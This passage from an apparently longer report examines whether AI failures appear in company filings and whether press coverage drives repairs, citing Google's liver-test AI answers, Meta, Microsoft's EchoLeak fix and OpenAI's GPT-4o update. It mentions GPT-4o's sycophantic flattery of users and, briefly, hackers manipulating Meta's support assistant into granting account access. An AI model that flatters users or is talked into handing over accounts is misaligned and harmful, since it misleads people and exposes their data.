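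Companies rarely changed their filings in response to a particular incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led the company to add details about the technology, product or harm involved. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts. In its next filing, Meta wrote more about the risks of AI agents but did not acknowledge that such an attack had occurred. Meta submitted the filing less than two weeks after the attacks began, so it may not yet have known about them.

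The study by Allmendinger and colleagues excludes companies that do not file with the regulator, including OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X. About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents they originally collected involved no company that files. Their results therefore cover Google Search and Copilot, but not ChatGPT or Grok. Filings also show only what companies tell investors. A company may have repaired a fault without disclosing it, and some disclosed faults may never have been repaired.

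### Does publicity lead to repairs?

Google's AI answers about liver tests provide some of the best evidence that press coverage prompts corrections. Google first removed the AI Overviews from two searches that The Guardian had examined, then removed them from reworded versions of those searches within hours of the newspaper naming them. Google had said that it was already reviewing the reworded searches, so it might have acted anyway, but the order of the removals closely followed the reporting.

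The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker, because OpenAI was also monitoring its own data. CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* reports that Altman called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying" on the same Sunday that OpenAI changed the prompt. Willison (2025) heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. A fault that affects hundreds of millions of people is likely to produce both press coverage and internal alarms, so outsiders cannot tell which led to the fix.

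Allmendinger and colleagues cite two studies from other settings. In one, AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. In the other, injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. In other cases, publicity came with legal or regulatory pressure. Meta, for example, stopped using face recognition on Facebook in late 2021, about eight months after a court approved its $650 million privacy settlement. News coverage may have helped create such pressure, but a settlement that large is a reason to act even without coverage.

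After a failure is publicized, companies often remove the visible symptom first, as happened with the liver-test queries and with Grok's images on X. This can be reasonable. After the prompt edit and the rollback, OpenAI planned to refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy, and leaving the flattery in place until the training was ready would have made little sense. But a company may stop after the first step because the complaints have stopped. Researchers can check a fix on a public feed by measuring the output again, but on a private surface they may have to rely on what the company tells them.

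Companies also repair many faults without any publicity. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw that let outsiders extract data through Copilot, before the researchers who found it announced it, though the prospect of an announcement may have encouraged the company. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that companies usually record engineering fixes, retraining and monitoring changes only in internal documents.

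Repairs that a company doesn't publicize make press coverage look more necessary than it is. Suppose a company repairs 1,000 faults in a year, 980 of them after its own tests or private complaints and 20 after press coverage. Outsiders see only the 20 and could conclude that the company repairs faults only after press coverage. To measure the effect of publicity, they would need to compare similar faults that did and did not become public, including those the company did not repair.

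OpenAI had not announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards, it promised to try to announce even subtle changes that could affect how people use ChatGPT, and to describe known limitations. If companies published this information for every product, outsiders could count at least some of the repairs they cannot see now.
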